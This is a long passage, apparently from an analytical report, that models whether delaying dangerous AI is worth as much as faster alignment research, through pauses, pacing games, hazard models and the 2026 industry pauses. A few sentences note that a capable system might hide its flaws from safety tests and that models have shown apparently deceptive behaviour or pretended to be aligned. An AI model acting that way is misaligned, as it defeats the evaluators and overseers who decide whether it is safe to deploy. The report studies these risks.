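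The zero in the last row assumes that alignment always arrives eventually. If there is a 20% chance that it never does, the pause has no natural end in those outcomes, and if developers eventually give up and resume, R is 20%. Developers couldn't be sure whether alignment would ever arrive, but they would have more reason to doubt it the longer they waited. If it were still unsolved in year 17, the probability that it would never be solved would have risen from 20% to 92%. Bostrom lists, among the dangers of pausing, that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone formally deciding on one.

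A conditional delay also comes at a good time for safety research. Bostrom expects rapid progress in the first weeks or months after researchers can study the actual system. In his model the danger begins only when developers launch superintelligence, so they can pause with the finished system in the laboratory. In a deadline model they must stop slightly earlier, with a system that is close to dangerous. If studying that system still doubled the speed of safety research, a one-year pause would cover two years of missing work and R would fall to 57.9%.

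Policies of this form have already been proposed. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people can adopt them without agreeing on whether the danger is near, as long as they agree on what to do if certain situations arise. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its research, and that other developers should pause related work once notified. They would resume only after analysing the capability and putting adequate precautions in place.

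### Knowing whether alignment is solved

A conditional delay, unlike an unconditional one, depends on a test of whether alignment is ready, and that test may be wrong. Suppose it has a 20% chance of passing an alignment method that doesn't work. An open-ended conditional delay then leaves a risk of 0.2 × 72.6% = 14.5%, even if researchers would eventually have solved alignment. If the test rejects a method that does work, the only effect is a longer delay.

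Repeated tests can make this worse. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its chance of causing catastrophe. A system with an 80% chance of catastrophe therefore passes one test in five. If developers launched after the first pass and the system didn't improve between tests, they would have a 67% chance of launching it within five attempts. The best policy in the model takes all the results into account. Even so, developers can use tests like these to identify a terrible system, but usually not to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

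Real evidence may be harder to read than that, since a capable system might hide its flaws. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog says it is unlikely that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time, and "even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded". *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also expects an ambiguous result, which would force people either to gamble on deploying superhuman AI or to block it without clear proof of danger. The disagreement Transformer reported over whether present methods are already good enough suggests that developers facing that choice would read the same evidence differently.

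A regulator could judge the evidence in place of the developers, and Carlsmith thinks this could work within one country, roughly as it does for aircraft. It is much harder between rival countries. Inspectors might need to see a project's most valuable secrets to judge its safety, and each government would expect those secrets to leak. Leaks would also help any illicit projects and so shorten the time a pause could last.

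### Being able to stop

A pause meant to last until alignment is ready may collapse before then. If it can last only five years, R is 34.5%, not zero. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could use controls on computing power to prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades. His main worry is better algorithms. By one estimate he cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. A real pause would probably slow the improvement in algorithms, because people would do less research and run fewer experiments.

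A single company has less time because if it pauses for longer than its lead, a rival will get there first. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival that starts six months behind overtakes a paused leader after about 12 months. That figure largely reflects the model's assumption about how quickly the rival catches up, so it isn't independent evidence of how long a company could wait. Gan adds that a company that has promised to stay under a monthly risk ceiling has to start its pause before it breaks the ceiling.

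Stopping new training may not be enough either. *We're Not Ready* warns that if thieves took a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and spread them widely, later improvements could make that model more dangerous without a new training run. It also warns that a campaign for a pause now might produce only a partial one, binding in some countries but not others.

It is also unclear whether anyone would act when the condition was met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a rule written in 2020 that would have required a pause once AI showed apparently deceptive behaviour or pretended to be aligned. It argues that models have since done these things, or come close, and that companies should therefore pause now. People can dispute whether the behaviour met the condition, and a company that wanted to continue would have a strong incentive to do so.

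### When would competing firms hold back?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. Each firm chooses a speed of development between zero and one at every moment. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g, also between zero and one. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, where the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that it hasn't happened yet) is constant or rising. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

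Under pacing, two equally advanced firms race until they reach the threshold, then advance at the threshold's speed, g. If they start moderately above it, they stop until safety catches up. If they start too far above it, they lose too much by waiting, so they keep racing. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses when to stop and wait. Two firms that stay on the threshold in effect follow an open-ended conditional delay, and their risk of disaster is zero.

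Whether they would choose to do this depends on what racing earns them. Say that a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than under pacing by (1 − g)(α − β). With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the results are:

| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
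| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing, but not permanent pacing |
| λ between the two limits | either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | pacing, but not universal racing |

In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on the other's. In one illustration, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Carlsmith gives a similar case with two countries. A country that rushes and gets there first faces a 50% risk of extinction, one that lets its rival get there first faces a 60% risk, and the risk is 10% if neither rushes. Each country has a reason to rush if it expects the other to, and a strong reason to hold back otherwise.

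Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less profit by staying at the threshold. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, so only racing is possible at a hazard of 0.3. If g rises to 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes possible at the same hazard. Faster safety research could therefore also delay dangerous capability. A deadline model that treats the two as separate leaves out this benefit. The result depends on both firms seeing exactly where the safety threshold is, so it doesn't solve the problem of knowing whether alignment is ready.

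Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm's new models stay secret for a fixed time before deployment, and profits and danger begin only when the firm deploys them. A firm that breaks away from pacing can then build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives only if the secret period is short enough. With the values above, g at 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.6, their formula gives a maximum of 0.09 units of the model's time. At a hazard of 0.9 the maximum is 0.61. (These units don't correspond to years.)

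An outside evaluator working inside each firm could shorten the secret period. One suggested example is METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This would help only in the middle range, because above the upper limit firms can sustain pacing however long the secrecy lasts, and below the lower limit even complete openness isn't enough.

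## Does the equivalence survive when harm is graded or builds up over time?

A strict deadline model treats alignment as either solved or unsolved when dangerous AI arrives. One alignment researcher has objected that this describes the goal unclearly. In a first launch to the moon, it matters whether the rocket gets there, not whether engineers had "solved" rocket alignment beforehand. The researcher also suggested that success might be a matter of degree, such as the share of AI-controlled resources that ends up serving human purposes.

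The equivalence doesn't need an all-or-nothing outcome. Suppose that expected harm depends in any way at all on the shortfall D, but on nothing else. Delaying dangerous AI by d years turns D into D − d, and so does bringing alignment forward by d years:

$$E[\text{harm}(A-(C+d))] = E[\text{harm}((A-d)-C)] = E[\text{harm}(D-d)]$$

The strict rule is the special case in which harm is 1 when D is above zero and 0 otherwise. The table adds two gentler rules, again using the invented example. Under the gradual rule, the chance of catastrophe is 50% if the two dates are the same, 84% if alignment is two years late and 16% if it is two years early. Under the proportional rule, humanity loses a tenth of the value of its future for each year that alignment is late, so it loses everything if alignment is ten or more years late.

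| Rule | Expected harm | After a one-year shift of either date |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 72.6% | 65.5% |
| Gradual | 71.1% | 64.5% |
| Proportional | 36.6% | 30.4% |

Graded harm changes who gains from a short delay. The earlier pessimist with a risk of 99% gained only 0.7 percentage points from the first year. Under the proportional rule, the same year is worth about 4 points, because it helps whenever alignment would have been up to ten years late. So a pessimist who thinks partial progress on alignment reduces the harm has a much stronger reason to want a short pause or a small advance in research.

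Harm might also depend on how much research is missing, as in Cook and Corlouer's model, rather than on how many years late the research is. These measures differ in a growing field, but delaying AI by a year still does exactly as much good as starting the whole research programme a year earlier.

### When the waiting itself is dangerous

The equivalence fails if harm depends on the dates themselves as well as the gap between them. Suppose that something else could cause a catastrophe at any time before C, with a constant hazard of λ a year. It might be a war, or an AI system too weak to count as dangerous in the original model. Humanity now has to survive until C and also have alignment ready by then. Moving either date by d years rescues the same outcomes as before, but a delay adds d years of exposure, so

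$$P(\text{survival with delay}) = e^{-\lambda d} \times P(\text{survival with acceleration})$$

With a hazard of 1% a year, the total risk in the invented example is 74.7%. Finishing alignment a year earlier lowers it to 68.2%, and delaying dangerous AI by a year lowers it to 68.5%. This difference of 0.3 percentage points hardly matters, but the choice between the two would matter a great deal if a dangerous AI system already existed during the wait.

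Gan models that situation. His hazard has two parts, a distinction he credits to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State hazard* is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. *Step hazard* is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. In simplified notation,

$$\text{hazard} = (s + kv)\,e^{-S}$$

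where s is the state hazard, k is the step hazard, v is the speed of capability progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both s and k can change as capability rises. Adding up the hazard over time gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month, for example, adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of about 11%.

Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months. If AI crosses a range of capability in six months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.05, the cumulative hazard is 0.11. At half speed, the crossing takes a year and the cumulative hazard is 0.17, because the state hazard accumulates for twice as long while the total step hazard stays the same. Slowing down therefore increases the risk, unless researchers use the extra six months to learn something that lowers s or k.

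### What a pause buys and what it costs

A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. Let H be the cumulative hazard still to come, w the current state hazard per month given existing safety knowledge, and m the rate at which researchers add to that knowledge during the pause. Suppose the pause lasts T months and development then continues exactly as it would have without the pause.

By the end of the pause, researchers have added mT of knowledge, which multiplies all the later hazard by e^(−mT). Meanwhile the world has lived with the existing model. That exposure starts at w a month and shrinks as knowledge accumulates, so over the whole pause it comes to w(1 − e^(−mT))/m. The new cumulative hazard is

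$$He^{-mT} + \frac{w\left(1-e^{-mT}\right)}{m}$$

If researchers had gained the same knowledge without a pause, the second term would disappear. With the invented values H = 1, m = 0.1, w = 0.02 and T = 12, the results are:

| | Cumulative hazard | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause and no extra knowledge | 1.00 | 63% |
| 12-month pause | 0.44 | 36% |
| Same knowledge without a pause | 0.30 | 26% |

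The pause is well worth having, but a year of delay no longer equals a year of extra safety research. It matches only about 8.2 months of it. (The last row is a little generous to research, because it assumes that all the extra knowledge is available at the start.)

The exchange rate gets worse as the pause gets longer. A very short pause is worth 80% of its length in extra research, compared with 68% for the 12-month pause. However long the pause, the cumulative hazard stays above w/m = 0.2, so the risk stays above 18%. Enough research without a pause could bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero.

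Subtracting the new cumulative hazard from H shows when a pause helps at all:

$$\text{hazard removed} = \frac{1-e^{-mT}}{m}\,(mH - w)$$

So a pause lowers the risk only if mH is greater than w, that is, if a month's learning removes more future hazard than the month's exposure adds. In the example, mH is 0.1 and w is 0.02. If w were 0.12, the 12-month pause would raise the risk from 63% to 68%. The condition doesn't contain T, so under these assumptions, if a short pause raises the risk, a longer one raises it more.

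### Early or late?

In Gan's 18-month scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. If safety research continues at its usual pace, a one-month pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.117, from 1.386. Later pauses help less, and after month 15.9 a pause increases the hazard. By then, pausing means another month of exposure to a model that is already dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

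Moving the idle research computers to safety work more than doubles the value of a month of pause at the start, to 0.255, and keeps that value positive until month 16.7. If the computers serve customers instead, further pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

That seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late, when researchers can study the finished system. Gan tests part of the argument by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and that half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later models. Neither change matters much alone. With both, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from month 0 to month 9.2. Starting then lowers the risk from 75% to 27%, compared with 30% for starting at once.

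Much of the remaining disagreement is about w. Bostrom sets w to zero because he assumes the danger from AI begins only at launch. In Gan's model the danger is already present while developers study the system. Which assumption is better depends on whether a company can study a very capable system without losing control of it. Bostrom does include longer exposure to existing AI in his list of ways a pause could backfire.

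A slowdown can also raise the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety research, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If that research produces no knowledge, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 points. Making companies do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds its extra time late, when state hazard is highest. A pause at the start can lower the risk by 4.7 points even when nobody learns anything, but only because companies catch up afterwards and spend less time at the dangerous levels. This result depends on the strong assumption that faster progress doesn't make step hazard worse.

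### Promising a limit on risk

The AI Futures Project has proposed a monthly ceiling on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1%. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both such a ceiling and that no capability would arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might take the lead after that. His ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total.

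Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times. With every computer doing safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work needs at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The two promises together allow 30 months, the normal 18 plus the 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, the work would take more than 30 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

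Gan proposes that the company learn first. It spends 12 months using all its computing power for safety, then replays its normal development path, as described earlier, and puts all leftover computing power into more safety research. The company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, he doesn't know whether any policy works. At 69%, the risk is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed case at the assumed productivity. The policy loses 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and customers get no services for the first 30 months.

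The policy combines a year's delay with a huge increase in safety research, so its benefit doesn't measure what the delay alone is worth. Most of that benefit would disappear if the company spent the year idle.

A fixed pause and a risk ceiling also have different effects if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, a fixed pause still ends on schedule, but with more risk remaining. His ceiling keeps delaying development until the risk is low enough, so the delay grows to 25 months, or to 52 months at a quarter of the assumed productivity. But a monthly ceiling by itself only weakly limits total risk, because a company could stay right at the limit every month. Over 30 months, Gan's ceiling would permit a total risk of up to 77%.

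### More safety research with no delay

In his paper on computing power, Gan also estimates the effect of faster safety research alone, assuming the research uses computing power that would otherwise have served customers, and uses more of it early. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, a starting risk of 75% falls to 51%, and a starting risk of 25% falls to 14%.

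Slowing capability research as well improves on this by less than one percentage point for the same loss to customers. How strongly this counts against delay depends on how Gan counts that loss. Finishing development frees the computing power that capability research was using, so if customers can have it at once, they lose a lot with every month of delay. If they would end up with less than about 63.5% of all computing power, they lose less when some is taken from capability research instead.

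The 8% and the 51% don't show that delay is better either, because the first policy leaves customers without any services until development is finished, while the second takes away only about a ninth of the services.

All these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on estimates from data. The project supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk at full speed and the 40% risk under a system of outside safety assessments. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that, for the pause to reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, a month of safety research at the usual pace must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. His calculations therefore can't be evidence that a year's pause is valuable, because he assumed that it was. The starting risk is also disputed. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys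 of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%.

### How long should a cautious developer wait?

Gan's condition for a useful pause is a version of an older rule. In 2021 Damon Binder proposed a simple model in which humanity can launch superintelligence at any time, and an aligned system would end all other dangers. Bostrom summarises the result as launching when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. More exactly, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch is greater than the yearly chance of extinction from another cause.

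Suppose that the risk from launching falls at a continuous rate r and that the background hazard is b, both per year. Waiting then stops being worthwhile when the launch risk has fallen to

$$\frac{b}{b+r}$$

If researchers reduce the launch risk by 10% a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch once the launch risk falls to about 1%. A government that cared only about its own survival and faced a 1% chance of destruction each year would launch at about 9%.

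Bostrom's basic model gives almost the same formula, but he counts the deaths of people now alive instead of human extinction. His background hazard is 2.5% a year, or an average of 40 more years of life. A successful launch reduces it to about 0.07% a year. At the same 10% rate of safety progress, his rule is to launch once the risk falls to about 19%.

The gap between 1% and 19% comes from what each rule counts as a loss, not from any disagreement about AI. Someone who cares mainly about future generations has a reason to wait much longer than someone who wants to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today.

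The waiting time also depends on the speed of safety research. These figures come from Bostrom's formula, with a launch risk of 50% today.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

In both Binder's and Bostrom's models, faster safety research can make an earlier launch the right choice because the safety work is done sooner. Very slow progress also favors launching early, since waiting then achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. A deadline model doesn't capture how faster research can bring the launch forward, because it holds the capability date fixed when alignment speeds up.

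### Can faster progress be safer?

If state hazard is the main danger, speeding up might reduce the total. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make this argument about technology in general. In their simplest model, each level of technology x has its own hazard δ(x), and technology passes through every level once. The cumulative hazard is then

$$\int \frac{\delta(x)}{\text{speed at } x}\,dx$$

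Doubling the speed halves the time at each level, and so halves the total hazard. This holds even if the next few levels are more dangerous than today's, because people would have had to pass through them anyway. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any constant speed. Stopping doesn't help either, since a permanent hazard, however small, eventually causes a catastrophe. They give the example of a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

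They also argue that growth makes societies more willing to pay for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the hazard could rise at first and later fall. The revised version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

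Step hazard, where each new technology is a single dangerous experiment, weakens the case for speed because doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk the same.

A bigger limitation is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up everything, including protective technology. In a deadline model, this means bringing A and C forward together, which leaves R unchanged. If the model includes state hazard, speeding everything up can lower the total risk because the world spends less time exposed. Delaying only AI by a year is a different change, and they say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technology for engineering pathogens may do more against pandemics than changing the speed of all research.

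They also construct a case in which faster technological growth can make extinction certain. Safety improves on a fixed schedule, dividing the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years, while dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k. With k at 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. With k at 0.8, the chance is 0.7%, and with k at 1 or more it is zero. This case is closer to a deadline model, where faster capability research does not bring alignment forward.

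## What does the equivalence settle between advocates of delay and of faster safety research?

The equivalence fixes what a year is worth, but people still have to work out what a year costs. For a small project that causes a pure shift,

$$\frac{\text{fall in risk}}{\text{cost}} \approx f_D(0) \times \frac{\text{net shift}}{\text{cost}}$$

The density f_D(0) cancels out of any comparison between delay and faster alignment research. An optimist with an R of 10% and a pessimist with an R of 90% should therefore rank two such projects in the same order, provided they agree on how many months each project gains and what it costs. If they rank the projects differently, they must disagree about the months gained, the cost, or side effects that the model leaves out. Carlsmith also thinks the hard questions about slowing AI are whether it is feasible and desirable in practice.

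### The case for buying time

In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, up from about 20%. They had in mind tests that would lead a company to hold back a dangerous model, meetings with staff at AI companies, and papers demonstrating theoretical safety problems in real systems. They assumed that AGI was 5–15 years away and that alignment would be hard.

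Part of their case concerns the size of the shift. They prefer to gain time at the end, once AI assistants can help, because a year of alignment research then might be worth 5–10 times as much as a year today. If researchers would use these assistants to finish alignment, and a one-year halt today would postpone the assistants too, then by the earlier pass-through rule the halt is worth only 0.1–0.2 years. In the invented example, that is 0.7–1.3 points, compared with the full 7.0 points for a year gained at the end.

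They also argue that most people would give up little alignment work by switching to delaying AI, because they find it plausible that the best researchers are 50–100 times as valuable as the median one. If ten of 300 researchers are each worth 50 median ones, a median researcher does 1/790 of the field's work. By the simple break-even rule, that person only has to delay dangerous AI by 11 hours for each year spent trying.

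In a comment on *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, Akash Wasil's 2022 repost of the essay, Linch guessed that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing capabilities, so slowing AI looked about 100 times less efficient than alignment research. If effort is constant and output is proportional to headcount, that ratio is right for the tactic of persuading people to stop capabilities work. Adding one person to 300 speeds up alignment by a 300th, and slowing capability research by the same proportion means persuading 100 of the 30,000 to stop.

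Another commenter, Emrik, replied that the 30,000 cancel out, because alignment researchers are racing against them too. Emrik is right about the value of a year, but Linch's ratio concerns how hard it is to gain one. Linch then clarified that AI companies would gladly adopt a cheap alignment method, whereas resistance to a slowdown probably grows with the number of people who have a stake in AI. Emrik answered that a larger industry also makes industry-wide rules more powerful. This considerably weakens Linch's argument from the ratio, since a limit on computing power slows everyone who needs it, regardless of how many there are.

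Other objections concern side effects. Max Clarke warned in the same discussion that clumsy outreach could make AI researchers less willing to cooperate later, while failed alignment research mostly wastes time. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that work intended for alignment has often advanced capabilities. Larsen and colleagues discuss the danger that slowing careful companies lets a less careful one build AGI first, which Larsen considered the strongest argument against their proposal. A deadline model can't include this danger, because in such a model whoever builds dangerous AI will use a safety method if one is ready.

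### The case for acceleration

In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue instead for speeding up AI applications that reduce risk, a broader category than alignment research. They think this is usually easier than slowing dangerous work, because one group can build a useful tool without anyone's agreement, while a slowdown fails if other developers do the work instead. They also consider it more cooperative, since almost everyone welcomes useful applications, but trying to slow a technology creates conflict with the people who want it.

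The first argument is about how hard it is to gain a year, and the second is about both difficulty and side effects. Neither implies that a year of delay, once obtained, would be worth less than a year of faster safety research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt still want slowing dangerous developments to be part of the overall effort, though they consider it less promising and less neglected.

But speeding up a useful application can also bring only a temporary gain, because other people might soon have done the same work. According to the appendices, new funding may only pay for work the market would have paid for anyway, or automation may soon make that work trivially cheap. The gain then lasts perhaps a year or two, until the rest of the market catches up, as with the earlier tool that somebody else would have built anyway. The case for acceleration is therefore strongest for work that companies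 have little reason to fund.

Some proposals would both delay AI and speed up safety research. In Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, "pacing" means moving resources away from the riskiest AI research once it passes a danger threshold. Some of those resources would go to making further automation safer, so C would come later and A earlier, and the two shifts would add. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly.

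### What were the pauses of 2026 worth?

In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. If every company had stopped all capability research for those two weeks, without catching up later or slowing safety research, R in the invented example would have fallen by 0.26 points. That is an upper limit on the effect of OpenAI's pause, because only one company paused and it paused only some of its work. If a rival was going to build dangerous AI first, C didn't change.

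OpenAI also held back its biggest training run for "a few weeks", according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. She points out that rivals can use that time to release better models and win over customers, investors and researchers. A company that pauses alone therefore bears most of the losses, even if C hardly changes.

Withholding a finished model doesn't by itself make C later, because the model already exists. OpenAI did this in September, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

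Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported. A six-week shift in C would be worth about 0.8 points. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. (He thinks this is slightly too low.)

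Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, expects more from waiting periods, during which a company can't use a new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, and its chief executive, Amodei, wants the law to require 60–90 days. The table applies Lifland's median estimates to the invented example. The result depends on whether C is the date when AI can fully automate AI research or the later date when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

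| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Fall in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 0.3 or 0.5 |
| 60–90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 1.1 or 2.0–2.8 |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. He also models very rapid progress in the near future. If dangerous AI is six years away on average, as the example assumes, these waits might delay it by a different amount.

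### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to advance alignment. In the invented example, one year of delay is worth 7.0 points and two years are worth 14.7 if none of the delay passes through to safety research. With a pass-through of 0.4, they are worth 4.1 and 8.5 points.

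Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models provide plenty of useful evidence. In the terms used here, he thinks pass-through has fallen a long way since 2023.

His plan has three steps. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments try to coordinate worldwide. He limits the delay from the second step to the lead that American companies have over China, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at about 6–7 months. If Chinese companies continued at their present pace, an American slowdown could delay dangerous AI by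 6–7 months at most, which is worth 3.4–4.0 points.

But Chinese companies might slow down too. The ChinaTalk analysis estimates that they would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If an American slowdown took away that help but Chinese companies otherwise kept their pace, the maximum delay would be between 6 and 14 months, and 14 months is worth 8.3 points. A two-year delay would still need Chinese cooperation or a much larger lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say clearly how large a lead would be enough.

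Amodei has since set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including the 60–90-day wait, but he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". By Lifland's estimates, the wait gains two to five months, well short of a year or two, though Amodei would let a government agency extend it substantially. Political opposition is another obstacle. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he wanted to keep the American lead, and Beijing called the proposals fearmongering, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported.

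### Holding superintelligence back until 2040

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios for *First look* that a delay gives society more time both to prepare and to solve the problems. R includes only the second benefit, and only for alignment.

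Setting a target date of 2040 differs from moving every possible capability date back by the same number of years. In the invented example, capability arrives after 6 years on average, and 2040 is about 13 years away, so the average delay is 7 years. If every capability date moves back by 7 years, R is 21%. If governments instead fix the date at exactly year 13, catastrophe happens only if alignment takes longer than 13 years, and R is 16%.

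The fixed date gives the longest delays where dangerous AI would have come soonest. If it was due in year 2, the delay is eleven years, and if it was due in year 9, the delay is four. Matching this by speeding up research would mean finishing alignment eight years sooner in every outcome. (Fixing the date at year 6 raised the risk earlier, but alignment is likely to be ready by year 13.)

For people with shorter timelines, the difference is much larger. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks there is a substantial chance that AI able to automate AI research arrives in 2027. If C has a mean of 2 years and a standard deviation of 1.5, and A stays the same, R is 95%. A seven-year shift lowers it to 50%, but a fixed date of year 13 still lowers it to 16%, because the original arrival date of dangerous AI no longer matters. The fixed date means an average delay of eleven years instead of seven.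 On these timelines, Amodei's extra year or two would lower R by only 2.9–7.0 points.

Pass-through removes most of the advantage of a fixed date. In the original example, if 0.4 of every delay carries over to alignment, R is 39% with the fixed date and 41% with the seven-year shift.

The date also has to hold. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI dangerous even on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. If the deal had a 30% chance of failing immediately, R would be 33% even without pass-through.

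Governments might never agree to the plan. Kokotajlo thought it was worth recommending even if "your audience is probably not going to listen". If the plan has a 10% chance of adoption and there is no pass-through, it lowers R by 5.7 points on average, about as much as a guaranteed shift of ten months.

The group's advice has become more urgent since then. Lifland wrote in December that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate Plan A or a stricter alternative called Plan S. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Plan S comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting dangerous AI development until it can continue without catastrophic risks. The halt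 has no target end date, so in a deadline model it is an open-ended conditional delay.

### A six-month slowdown or 10% more safety effort?

Suppose governments halve the growth of computing power for AI for one year. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), this halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete, so AI makes half a year's progress in that year and later milestones come six months late. The model assumes that AI can't accelerate through better software alone, and the delay stays at six months only if companies don't catch up afterwards. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, companies can catch up rapidly only if the restriction ends suddenly or they evade it, and only if progress can largely return to where it would have been.

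If companies don't catch up, the slowdown is worth 0.5 years, or 3.4 points in the invented example. With a pass-through of 0.4, it is worth 0.3 years, or 2.0 points.

The alternative is a permanent 10% increase in safety effort, which in a field of about 600 people means about 60 more people at first. How much this gains depends on how the field grows and how much extra research the extra effort produces (the pass-through). The last column gives the pass-through at which this increase and the slowdown gain the same amount.

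| Assumption about safety effort | Net shift (years) | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Break-even pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, with output proportional to effort | 0.69 | 4.7 | −0.38 |
| Growing at 20% a year, with output proportional to effort | 0.36 | 2.4 | 0.28 |
| Growing at 20% a year, with output rising 1.23 times when effort doubles | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.67 |

Under the first assumption, extra effort lowers the risk more than the slowdown does, unless the slowdown speeds up safety research. Under the last, which uses Cook's guess about diminishing returns, the slowdown lowers the risk more unless over two thirds of it passes through to safety research. That break-even point runs from 0.46 to 0.87 across his 90% range for the guess, so if returns diminish as he expects and pass-through is 0.4, the slowdown lowers the risk more.

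Hiring 60 people is much easier than getting governments to restrict a whole industry. If those people campaigned for the slowdown instead of doing safety research, they would have to raise its chance of adoption by 54 percentage points to reduce the risk as much as their research would have, assuming diminishing returns and a pass-through of 0.4. With no pass-through, they would still have to raise it by 32 points. The choice therefore depends on how much a campaign can change the chance of a slowdown, which is close to what Linch and Emrik were arguing about.

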